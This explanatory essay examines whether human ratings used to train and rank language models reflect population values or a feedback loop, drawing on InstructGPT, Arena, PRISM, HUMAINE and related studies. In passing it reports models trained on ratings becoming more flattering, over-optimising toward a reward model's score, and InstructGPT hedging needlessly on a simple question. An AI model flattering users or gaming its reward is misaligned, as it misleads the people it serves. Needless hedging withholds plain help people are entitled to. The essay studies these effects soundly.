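# Do human ratings of language model outputs reflect what the population values, or a feedback loop?

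## How human ratings shape a model, and where a loop could form

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, having learned from a huge body of writing which pieces tend to follow which. That training lets it answer a question in many ways but does little to make it answer the way people would like. Nobody has written down a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people. They show a person two answers to the same request, record which one the person picks, and train the model to write more answers like the one chosen. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who choose between answers are called raters, whether they are paid annotators, survey participants or volunteers voting on a website.

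Companies and researchers use the same kind of judgement to rank finished models against each other. Both uses make most sense if raters' choices are evidence of what people in general want. But the answers raters compare come from earlier models, which earlier raters helped to shape, and many raters have already read a lot of model-written text elsewhere. The choices may reveal values that the wider population would hold anyway. The alternative, which we call circular reinforcement, is that models, raters and rankings have partly produced the preferences that they then appear to confirm.

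### From one choice to a new model

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT, is an early and unusually well-documented case. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts (a prompt is whatever a user types in), and trained GPT-3, its general text model at the time, to imitate those answers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one the rater chose, so a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

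The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, to score the preferred answer in each pair higher than the other. The reward model then took over the rating from the contractors. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that scored higher. The team also penalised the language model for moving far from its starting version, because too much optimisation for the score leads to answers that the reward model overrates. After training, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

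Ranking and retraining can then repeat, with raters comparing outputs from the current best model. InstructGPT already had some of this circularity, since its prompts came mostly from customers trying earlier InstructGPT versions. Repeated rounds are now normal practice. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers want preference pairs to come from the same family of models they are training, because models behave differently and comparing answers from unrelated models teaches less. Data vendors typically deliver a batch every week under a contract of about six weeks. Some chat products also show ordinary users two answers and ask which they prefer. Some raters are now AI models. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest systems is unknown, which makes it harder to treat those systems as a record of human preferences.

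To turn choices into numbers, reward models and leaderboards both rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each item a score $s$. The probability that a rater picks A over B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Run backwards, the formula converts a win rate $p$ into a score gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If A wins 70% of the time, the gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. A win rate of 50% is a gap of zero. Only gaps carry information: adding ten to every score changes nothing. Gaps also add up, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula puts A ahead of C by about 1.69, a win rate of roughly 84%. For a reward model, the "items" are individual answers, and Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs by minimising

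$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $r$ is the reward model's number for a prompt $x$ and an answer, $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function in the Bradley-Terry formula. The quantity is large when the reward model puts the loser on top.

This conversion loses a good deal of information. The gap is 0.85 whether seven people in ten always prefer A or every person picks A seven times out of ten. It is also the same whether people liked answers of type A before they ever used a chatbot or learned to like them from using chatbots.

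### Two public records of what raters choose

Developers keep most of their preference data to themselves, so public argument about the question leans heavily on two sources.

Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models side by side, and vote that the left is better, the right is better, they tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Each model's score comes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes. University researchers started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, and it took its present name in 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total above 3 million votes, and when Arena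 announced its new name, it claimed more than 5 million monthly users.

The votes are clearly more than noise. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students re-judge a sample of battles blind, checking facts as they went, and the students agreed with the original voters between 73% and 83% of the time. They agreed with each other 79% of the time in one set of battles and 90% in another. But this agreement doesn't show that the voters represent the wider population. The platform's founders expected mostly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the newest models, and the graduate students were presumably familiar with chatbots too. The platform hides the models' names during voting, but someone who uses one company's assistant all day may still be more comfortable with its style.

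To build PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the paid-research platform Prolific (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). They matched the British and American samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Before talking to any model in the study, participants completed a survey about what an AI model should be like, using sliders to mark how much it mattered that a model be factual or creative, for example, or that it reflect their values. They then held up to six conversations each, some on any topic they liked, some about their values and some about a controversial subject. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, replied to the opening message. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it, and the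 best-rated model continued the conversation. The researchers instructed the models to keep replies within 50 words so that length would not influence the ratings. The study produced 8,011 conversations.

PRISM is useful here because it first asked people what they wanted from a model and then recorded which answers they rewarded. The two correlated only weakly, though Kirk and colleagues suspect that the particular conversations, the models on offer or the design of the task might explain this. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a 2026 paper on stated preferences, collects earlier findings that give reasons to expect such a gap. Raters reward features nobody asked them to judge. They prefer answers that agree with them, and they take assertive answers to be more factual than they are. PRISM is also limited by its sample, which leans white, Western and educated. Most participants came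 to the survey with some experience of language models, since 84% reported that they had already used one, either directly or inside another product.

### What would make a preference a population value

Suppose raters today choose an answer in bullet points over the same answer in plain paragraphs 70 times out of 100. This preference is a population value if it would be just as strong in that population had developers trained earlier models differently, for example if the first popular chatbots had written plain paragraphs and everybody had spent the following years reading those. If the same people would then have chosen the bullet points only 50 times out of 100, the earlier models caused 20 of the 70 percentage points.

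This definition rules out only preferences that come from language models, so a taste for bullet points that people picked up from textbooks and office memos still meets it. How many people share a preference doesn't matter. A nearly unanimous preference for bullet points would fail the definition if people had learned it from the same few chatbots. People could also be evenly split over how a model should talk about religion, and their views would still meet the definition if the reasons for the split long predate chatbots.

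Nobody can observe what would have happened with different chatbots, so the evidence has to be indirect, and it has to generalise well beyond the raters who supplied it.

InstructGPT generalised fairly well to new raters from the same pool. Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate set of contractors who produced no training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. The team also trained reward models on ratings from four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the remaining fifth, where accuracy in predicting preferences fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. These results are good evidence that the model had not simply learned the quirks of particular individuals, although the new contractors came from the same vendors as the original ones.

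Generalizing from such a pool to the whole population is harder. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three-quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had fitted the model to a specific group of people, not to any broader notion of human values. Census-matched samples like PRISM's British and American ones are the obvious remedy, at least for the traits they match.

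Random sampling does not correct for exposure, meaning how much model output a person has already read, and from which models. If a population uses chatbots every week, even a perfect random sample measures what people want after using chatbots every week. To estimate what they would want without that use, the results also have to carry over to people with little exposure, who are scarce and probably unusual in other ways. In PRISM, 16% of participants, about 240 people, reported no prior use, and some of them may well have used a model without knowing it.

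In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that training methods often rest on the assumption that human preferences are stable, universal and objective.

### Four routes by which a loop could form

Developers may select raters who agree with them. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT measured how often candidates matched the researchers' judgements, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement both on flagging sensitive content and on ranking answers. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Companies have good reason to screen for careful raters, but a developer that picks raters who share its taste and then cites their approval as proof of quality is partly citing its own preferences. The effect looks modest for InstructGPT, because held-out contractors who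 had not been screened made similar choices. Arena doesn't screen its raters, but people who enjoy trying out chatbots are more likely to take part.

Raters also choose only among answers that models have already written. Lambert points out that the winning answer in a preference pair is often just better than the alternatives, not correct or ideal. If every model opens with a compliment, votes can't show that people would prefer none. Arena's "both are bad" button lets voters reject both answers, but not say what they wanted instead. Kirk and colleagues found in their 2023 review that most schemes for collecting training data had no option to reject all the answers. The penalty for straying from the starting model further narrows the range of answers. Answers written by people, such as the contractors' demonstrations for InstructGPT, do add material from outside the models.

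Both of these routes can operate even if nobody's tastes change. Training can exaggerate a leaning that raters already had, or lock in whatever the first models happened to do.

In a loop formed by exposure, the raters themselves change, because they read a lot of model output and come to like or expect what they read. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that Arena voters became steadily more likely to call both answers bad when judging models that had not changed, while the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner stayed level in 2024. This is a rise in standards, but it does not show that what people like has changed.

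Rankings can steer both developers and users. LMArena told its voters in 2025 that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained" and which ones companies release. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets developers test several unreleased variants anonymously and receive conversation data from those tests. A high rank may also bring a model more users, whose taste it could then shape. The winner's style also becomes the obvious one for competitors to copy.

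### What each side predicts

If the training raters' choices express values that the population already holds, their colleagues, a census-matched sample, and people who hardly use chatbots should all tend to agree with them. Heavy and light chatbot users of the same age and education should make similar choices. If two developers start from very different models but collect ratings from the same population, their models' answers should become more similar. A style that no earlier model used should be able to win in ratings as soon as somebody offers it, provided people want it.

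If there is a feedback loop, agreement should be high among experienced raters and lower among people with little exposure to assistants. People should also lean towards the style of the assistant they already use, and developers who start from different models should end up with different results, each with satisfied raters. The menu and selection routes can distort a model without changing anyone's taste, so the sign of those would be that preferences change when people see an answer from outside the usual range, or when the raters come from a pool that no developer picked.

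Both accounts predict that today's raters will mostly agree with each other and will prefer new models to old ones, so a result like InstructGPT's 85% fits both. If the shared-values predictions failed, that would not always be evidence of a loop. Raters might represent some groups accurately and not others. Many of their choices might also be nearly random because they hardly care about either answer, in which case there is no settled preference for a model to have shaped.

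## The view that raters' preferences are widely shared

If most people want roughly the same things from an answer, a small group of raters is enough. About 40 contractors supplied the ratings behind InstructGPT, a tiny number compared with everyone who has since used an assistant trained in a similar way. Suppose 70% of a population prefers answer A to answer B. A random group of 40 will contain a majority for A more than 99 times in 100, whatever the population's size. The size of the group therefore matters much less than whether its members want what other people want. OpenAI didn't pick its contractors at random, so the case for shared preferences depends on how closely one set of raters' preferences match another's.

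### Agreement among the InstructGPT raters

Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Held-out contractors, who had produced none, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

These rates can be consistent with a good deal of consensus, even though they sound low next to the 50% that coin flips would produce. If every rater independently sides with the majority with probability $q$, two raters agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so an agreement rate of 72.6% means that $q$ is about 84%. The same rate could also arise if everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and picked at random on the other 55%. In that case, no method could correctly predict individual choices more than 72.6% of the time.

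The team's reward models came close to that figure, at 69.6%, even for raters they hadn't learned from. Including a person's ratings in the training data raised the models' score for that person by less than three percentage points.

One objection is that screening may have produced this agreement, because OpenAI selected the training raters partly for agreeing with its researchers. OpenAI also graded candidates' answers to sensitive prompts, asked them for which cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech, and made the final choice subjectively. The unseen raters behind the 69.6% had passed the same screening, so that figure can't be used to rule this out. The held-out contractors, whom OpenAI didn't screen, agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened raters did. This is partial evidence against the objection, because the unscreened group should have agreed less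 if screening were the cause.

The written instructions are a more serious problem. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. People who follow the same instructions will agree partly because of the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect, for example, that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had asked raters to reward humility. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. New raters with the same instructions might well have approved of the hedging, but their approval wouldn't be much evidence that the public wants it.

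Beating plain GPT-3 was also fairly easy. On tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21% of the time, and hardly anyone wants invented facts. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a well-chosen prompt, the share of comparisons that InstructGPT won fell from 85% to 71%. The held-out test is good evidence that strangers agree on basic competence, but weaker evidence that they agree on tone, length or how to handle a controversial question.

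### A short list of reasons

Strangers might agree because they judge answers by the same few ordinary qualities. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) looked for these qualities in votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers kept 18,319 English-language votes that followed a single question and had a clear winner. The voters hadn't given reasons, so the researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4o each question, both answers and the voter's choice, and asked it why the voter had chosen that answer.

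GPT-4o generated 4,469 different reasons and merged similar ones into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of votes. These covered more than 89% of the original reasons. Most votes had two reasons. Clarity appeared in 48% of votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

To check the list, the team recruited 50 people in the United States through Prolific and showed each 20 comparisons. The participants had to say why somebody else had preferred the winning answer. They could tick more than one of six options: GPT-4o's reason for that vote, four reasons taken from other votes, and "other reason(s)". They ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" only 8.35% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude from this that their categories cover over 90% of real human preferences.

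This conclusion is too strong. The participants were guessing at strangers' motives, and someone who has ticked a plausible reason has little need to tick "other" too. The 89% is also a share of reasons, so it doesn't measure how much people differ. Two voters who both care about clarity can disagree about which answer is clearer, and thoroughness often conflicts with conciseness.

Some of the categories correspond to real qualities of the answers. When the researchers trained models on votes from a single category, the models improved on that quality in roughly 40% of cases, and training on the conciseness votes shortened answers by 60%. But people who praise answers in the same words may still choose different answers.

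### Predicting choices, up to a point

If an AI model's explanations capture why people vote as they do, those explanations should help predict votes the model hasn't seen. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes an attempt to predict votes this way. HUMAINE is the company's continuing study of how people in the United Kingdom and the United States experience AI. Each participant talks to two unnamed models about any topic, compares them on four dimensions, including communication style and trust, and picks an overall winner. By June 2026, 23,707 people had taken part, and the study had collected 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

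Prolific's researchers scored every conversation for length, structure, hedging, flattery and quality, and trained predictors of which model would win. The predictors were right about 66% of the time, and did equally well on raters whose votes the team had left out of training. This extends the InstructGPT result from a few dozen contractors to thousands of ordinary people. Age, country, education and ethnicity explained only about 1% of the variation in how people judge, although groups rank the models somewhat differently.

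Nothing the team tried raised the 66% by much. An AI judge that read both conversations, sometimes along with the rater's own past reasoning, added about one point. Sorting raters into hidden types added nothing. The researchers also had a language model explain votes whose winners it knew, turned those explanations into features such as "cites named sources", and scored conversations on them without revealing who had won. This made prediction 1.4 points worse. Prolific concludes that the model's confident explanations were rationalisations. Vodrahalli and colleagues got their reasons in a similar way, so the same doubt applies to their list.

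Prolific takes the 66% to mean that people who choose a winner mostly agree about which answer was better. On this reading, they share a common standard, and the misses come mainly from close calls. That may be right, but the number alone doesn't establish it. A predictor that correctly identified the winner in 32% of votes and flipped a coin for the rest would also score 66%, so the figure doesn't mean that taste is two-thirds shared and one-third personal.

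In the remaining third, the predictors may have missed something real, such as whether the advice suited the person's situation. People may also be inconsistent and choose differently on another day. Prolific says it can't yet tell these explanations apart because it hasn't run a study that shows the same people the same comparisons twice. A single underlying factor accounts for 65% of the variation in its rating questions, and Prolific suspects that the match with 66% is no coincidence. That seems doubtful, since a share of variance and a rate of correct guesses are different quantities, and random guessing would already be correct 50% of the time.

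Older results suggest that inconsistency is at least part of the answer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected four human judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers. The fourth judgement matched the majority of the other three only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. Scores that people gave to answers one at a time conflicted with direct comparisons of the same answers in 58% of cases. Ties inflate that figure, and conflicts were more common when the two answers were close in quality.

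### Fine-tuning for one person or for everybody

The unexplained part could also be stable individual taste. If so, a model trained on one person's ratings should please that person much more than a pooled model, which is trained on everyone's ratings and has no information about the individual.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real people. In September 2025 the researchers brought back 530 participants from the PRISM study, from 52 countries, who had first given ratings about two years earlier. The researchers started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained on general preference data. They trained one version further on all the PRISM ratings pooled. For another version, they added a short numerical code for each participant, learned from that person's ratings. A third approach added a description of the participant to the prompt without changing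 the model's training.

For each of four themes, participants talked once to all four models side by side, without knowing which was which. They picked a favourite after the first reply, continued each conversation, and then ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and gave the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

| Model | Favourite after first reply (chance is 25%) | Rating compared with original model | Weekly price compared with original model |
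|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual's ratings | 31.8% | +5.78 points | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 points | +$0.33 |
| Original Llama | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 points | −$0.22 |

Pooled training produced about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. The extra 1.46 points from individual training were statistically significant, but Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions in the final rankings. They had thought that training on people who want contradictory things might produce a model that suits nobody, but it didn't. This fits with *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, in which Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that personal information improved predictions of PRISM choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

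This is probably the best evidence for the shared-preferences view, because the researchers gave individual differences a fair chance to matter and they mattered little. But most participants had held only about six conversations in the original study, which isn't much to learn a person's taste from. Kirk and colleagues also note that a pooled model can learn what people want when they ask a certain kind of question. If participants returned with the same interests, the pooled model may already have suited them for that reason. Participants also weren't fully consistent. The model they rated highest was the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of trials, which limits how much any personal training could gain.

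Individual criteria can matter a lot when a test is built around them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs answers according to what particular users said they needed. Reward models with no information about the user still got 70–75% right, because many personal wishes overlap with general ones such as clear structure. Accuracy rose to about 98–99% when the models had the user's criteria. A near-perfect score is expected because those criteria define the right answer, but the gap shows that a pooled model can look good on average while missing what a given person asked for. *PEBS* (2026) notes that some people use the top of a 0–100 scale freely and others rarely do, so a model fitted to all the scores at once fits an average rater who may not match anyone.

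Pooled ratings also partly reward length. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by about 1.57, and the further-trained models wrote longer replies. When the researchers adjusted for length, the pooled model lost much of its advantage, while the individual version kept a significant part of its own. Further training also made the models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to both traits even at equal length, though specific, concrete content raised ratings more than either trait did.

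HUMAINE voters, by contrast, did not reward length. Longer answers were slightly less likely to win, and wins on substance outnumbered wins on length or flattery by about 2.5 to 1. One plausible explanation is that PRISM-X replies were only around 300 characters long, so extra text usually added information, whereas HUMAINE answers might already have been long. If so, people in both studies may want enough information, and a preference for longer answers reflects the answers they were shown more than the raters themselves. Flattery did help in HUMAINE too, but only modestly once the researchers adjusted for differences in model quality.

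### Common preferences without a known origin

Suppose, then, that pooled models work because people really do have similar preferences. It doesn't follow that people would have had these preferences without chatbots. The Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section makes it easy to see why. Write the log-odds that person $i$ chooses a bullet-point answer over a plain one as

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = b + eX_i + u_i$$

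where $b$ is the average preference that people would have anyway, $X_i$ is how much model output the person has read, $e$ is the effect of reading it, and $u_i$ is the person's own departure from the average. If everyone has had about the same exposure, a pooled model learns the sum $b + eX$ and can't separate its parts.

Training on individuals' ratings doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. Its benefit depends on how much people differ, so we would expect a small benefit whether people have always wanted similar things or have learned to from the same few chatbots. A feedback loop could even make a pooled model more accurate over time by making people more alike.

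The timing of the InstructGPT work is some evidence against a feedback loop. Its contractors rated answers before ChatGPT existed, so years of using chatbots can't explain why they preferred answers that followed instructions and invented fewer facts. People had long wanted the same from reference books and colleagues.

PRISM-X provides a second comparison over time. Among the returning participants, daily use of language models rose from 5.3% to 32.3% between 2023 and 2025, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. Yet when the researchers showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Fewer than half edited the text, and most edits were small. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50%. In 2025, people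 also preferred a model produced from the 2023 ratings.

If exposure to chatbots were quickly changing what people want, these changes would probably be larger. But people readily agree with general statements they wrote themselves, and someone can keep asking for "clear and honest answers" while their idea of a clear answer shifts towards whatever their chatbot produces. Kirk and colleagues also had no comparison group that avoided chatbots, and by 2025 they would have struggled to find one among their participants. The timing evidence is therefore fairly good for broad wishes such as accuracy and following instructions, but much weaker for format, length and tone.

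## The view that raters speak for some groups and not others

A model trained on pooled ratings can please people on average and still serve some of them badly. A 60% win rate can mean that everyone slightly prefers the winning answer, or that four people in ten always prefer the other one. If people often hold opposed preferences that divide by age, religion or country, the population has no single preference for raters to capture. The model's behaviour then depends on which groups the developer hired raters from.

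### Whose opinions early models matched

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. They scored the similarity between two sets of answers to a question as

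$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of possible answers and $W$ is the average number of steps that one set would have to move along the scale to match the other. If a whole group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and a model always answers "a fair amount", $W$ is 1 and the score is about 0.67.

All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Models trained only on internet text came closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. InstructGPT's contractors were also mostly young and educated. Almost none were over 65, and people over 65 were among the groups the models matched worst. The choice of contractors may not be the cause, because the models without any human feedback matched older people poorly too. Santurkar and colleagues also caution that OpenAI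 hadn't published who rated answers for its commercial models.

The shift towards wealthier people's opinions was small compared with the overall drop in how closely the models matched people's opinions. OpenAI's davinci, which had no feedback training, had a match score of 0.801 for people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 for people earning $100,000 or more. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 and 0.708. The match got worse for both groups because the newer model usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, while real Democrats were more divided. Feedback training can apparently make a model give the majority view almost every time.

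These models are long obsolete, and multiple-choice answers may not carry over to conversation. Outsiders also have little information about the raters behind current models, which makes the comparison hard to repeat. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their training data, Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States, 68% were White and about 80% were 45 or younger. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that it works with several "data work platforms" that manage the workers, without saying who the workers are.

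### Changing who gets asked

PRISM was designed partly to measure how much the choice of raters matters. Prolific's workers are concentrated in Europe and North America, so Kirk and colleagues ran separate studies in 33 other countries and set quotas to give each world region a similar number of participants. The ranking of the 21 models varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa.

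Some of this is probably noise, because the order of the top ten models also changed a great deal when the researchers drew random groups of 100 people. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model may rank low in a region because people there asked about something it handles badly. But topics don't fully explain the differences, since people who asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, still disagreed about the answers.

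Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample, picked the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how everyone else had rated it. When only men chose, people who weren't men tended to be worse off. When only White participants chose, non-White participants did worse than under a representative panel, but the American sample as a whole did slightly better, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-White panel.

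No model in the American sample won more than 45% of the time when it appeared among four answers. This is weaker evidence for group differences than it may seem, because chance would give each model 25%, and people with identical tastes would also split their votes if several answers were about equally good.

### HUMAINE's attempt at a representative ranking

The largest test of group differences comes from *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), the first full paper on HUMAINE, Prolific's study of British and American users. The researchers recruited 23,404 people across 22 strata, groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant sent every message to two unnamed models at once, out of 28 in the study, in a conversation of at least three turns. Participants compared the two models on four qualities and then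 overall, and could call a tie on any of the five questions.

The researchers analysed the votes with a hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to handle ties:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to one, and $\nu$ sets how common ties are. When two models are evenly matched, a $\nu$ of about 0.22 gives ties 10% of the time. The advantage $\eta$ is A's general score minus B's, plus an adjustment for how much people of the rater's age, ethnicity and politics favour one of the two models. "Hierarchical" means that the analysis estimates all the group adjustments together and shrinks them towards zero unless the data support larger ones. This stops the analysis from treating a few odd votes in one group as a distinctive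 taste.

The researchers then applied post-stratification, which reweights the results of each group to match its share of the population. Suppose 70% of young people and 40% of older people prefer answer A, and 60% of the sample is young. The raw result is

$$0.6 \times 70\% + 0.4 \times 40\% = 58\%$$

If only 30% of the population is young, the corrected result is

$$0.3 \times 70\% + 0.7 \times 40\% = 49\%$$

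A's support has fallen from 58% to 49%, although nobody has changed their vote. With these preferences, A wins whenever more than a third of the population is young, so the winner can depend on whether "the population" means all adults, adults who use chatbots, or one company's customers. Neither percentage matches A's support among young people or among older people.

Petrova and colleagues weight age, ethnicity and politics separately and add up the effects, which could miss effects that depend on a combination of traits. When they checked tie rates, combinations of two traits accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation between groups. The 50% figure, for politics and ethnicity in the UK, comes partly from very small groups, including one with 26 observations.

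### One leader and several rankings

After reweighting, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It also came first on each of the other four questions. But a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older.

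HUMAINE therefore gives some support to the shared-preferences view as well. If British and American users wanted very different things, one model would be unlikely to lead on every question and come first among older people in both countries. But young Americans put another model first, and the 95.6% is the estimated probability that Gemini has the highest average score, not the share of people who prefer it.

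Rank shifts can also exaggerate disagreement. Many of the lower-placed models had scores too close to tell apart, so a tiny difference in taste could move one of them several places. This would fit Prolific's later finding that demographic traits explain only about 1% of the variation in how people judge. Age groups can agree on most comparisons and still disagree about which of several good models is best. Age differences may also partly reflect how much people have used chatbots.

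HUMAINE participants called a tie for overall winner only 10% of the time (from 9.7% among the youngest to 12.5% among the oldest), but 65% of the time for trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suspect that open-ended conversations seldom bring out differences in ethics or safety. That seems right, since 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, and somebody who asks for a recipe learns little about how a model would discuss abortion. HUMAINE may therefore underestimate how much groups disagree about values.

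All three authors work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to participants and supplied the ones in this study. They argue that rankings based on self-selected volunteers, such as Arena's, hide real differences between groups, and that careful demographic sampling would fix this. That conclusion is good for Prolific's business. However, they released the data for others to check, and the company's later 1% figure does little to help its sales. PRISM isn't a fully independent check, because its participants also came through Prolific, and Kirk and colleagues thank Andrew Gordon, a HUMAINE author, for his advice as a Prolific consultant.

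### Answers that leave little to disagree about

Groups can reveal different values only if the answers they compare differ in values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary model answers differ in this way. The team, mostly at Meta, had the polling company YouGov recruit nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, each with four possible answers. The researchers selected three of the answers to vary in values, with one at each end of a scale and a balanced one in between. The fourth was a Llama model's usual reply.

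Most of the prompts used one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the second from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. On the first scale, for example, a person who writes that they are struggling with a loss could get an answer that appeals to their faith or one that says healing takes time.

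People's choices were spread widely across both scales in all five countries. When 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of their scores fell in the corner for secular and self-expressive values, compared with only 41% of people's scores. In 60–80% of cases, a model asked for four answers didn't produce a single one that leaned towards tradition, or a single one that leaned towards security. Raters who want such answers can't choose them when the model doesn't produce any.

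The 41% probably overstates how deeply people are divided. Average scores clustered around the balanced answers, so the participants didn't form two opposing camps. Each person saw only about 14 prompts on these scales. If those were split evenly across the scales, someone choosing at random among the three selected answers would typically score about 0.15 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. Some of the spread would therefore appear even if the participants had no consistent values. The researchers also used GPT-4o to classify the models' answers, and it misclassified 9–20% of the test cases, depending on the language and scale.

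A training experiment by the same team is harder to dismiss. The researchers took PRISM's opening prompts and original answers, and replaced the human ratings with those of an AI judge that always favoured one value, such as tradition. Even so, models fine-tuned on the judge's choices barely changed. The researchers then asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" and repeated the training on those. The new models beat the originals on the chosen value in roughly 70–90% of comparisons.

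This weakens some of the best evidence for shared preferences. In PRISM-X, training on individuals' ratings added little to training on pooled ratings, but both methods used PRISM data. If training on PRISM's answers couldn't make a model favour tradition even when every rating did, a few dozen ratings from one traditional person were unlikely to. The PRISM-X result may still hold for qualities that did vary among the answers, such as length and concreteness.

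Zhang and colleagues used the more varied answers to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and about two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree. This was mostly impossible in PRISM, where everyone wrote their own prompts.

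More varied answers don't always reveal deep disagreement, though. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts about sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to each. OpenAI generated three of the four answers to reflect different realistic opinions. It then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers with access to the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness, and the disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

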